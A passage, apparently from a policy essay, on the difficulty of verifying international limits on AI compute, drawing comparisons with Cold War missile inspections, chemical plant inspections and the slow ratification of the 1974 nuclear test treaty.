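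Governments would also depend much more on companies. In 1988 the United States had to prepare one private missile plant for permanent Soviet inspectors. AI laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would produce many of the records needed to monitor compute, and each has different secrets to protect. A cloud provider might be willing to admit inspectors when its customers are not. Chemical inspections show that thousands of private plants can tolerate occasional visits, but those visits seldom threaten a company's most valuable asset.

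Slow negotiations also mattered less for older treaties. The 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests took 16 years to ratify, largely because of arguments about verification, but its 150-kiloton limit meant the same thing in 1990 as it had in 1974. Over 16 years, better chips and algorithms would make almost any limit on compute obsolete.

Finally, states have accepted counting more readily than any other kind of access, but counting would not reveal a prohibited training run in time. Daley points out that a system that detects the run only after the owner has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Usage records could give a warning in time, but governments have much less experience of accepting anything like them.
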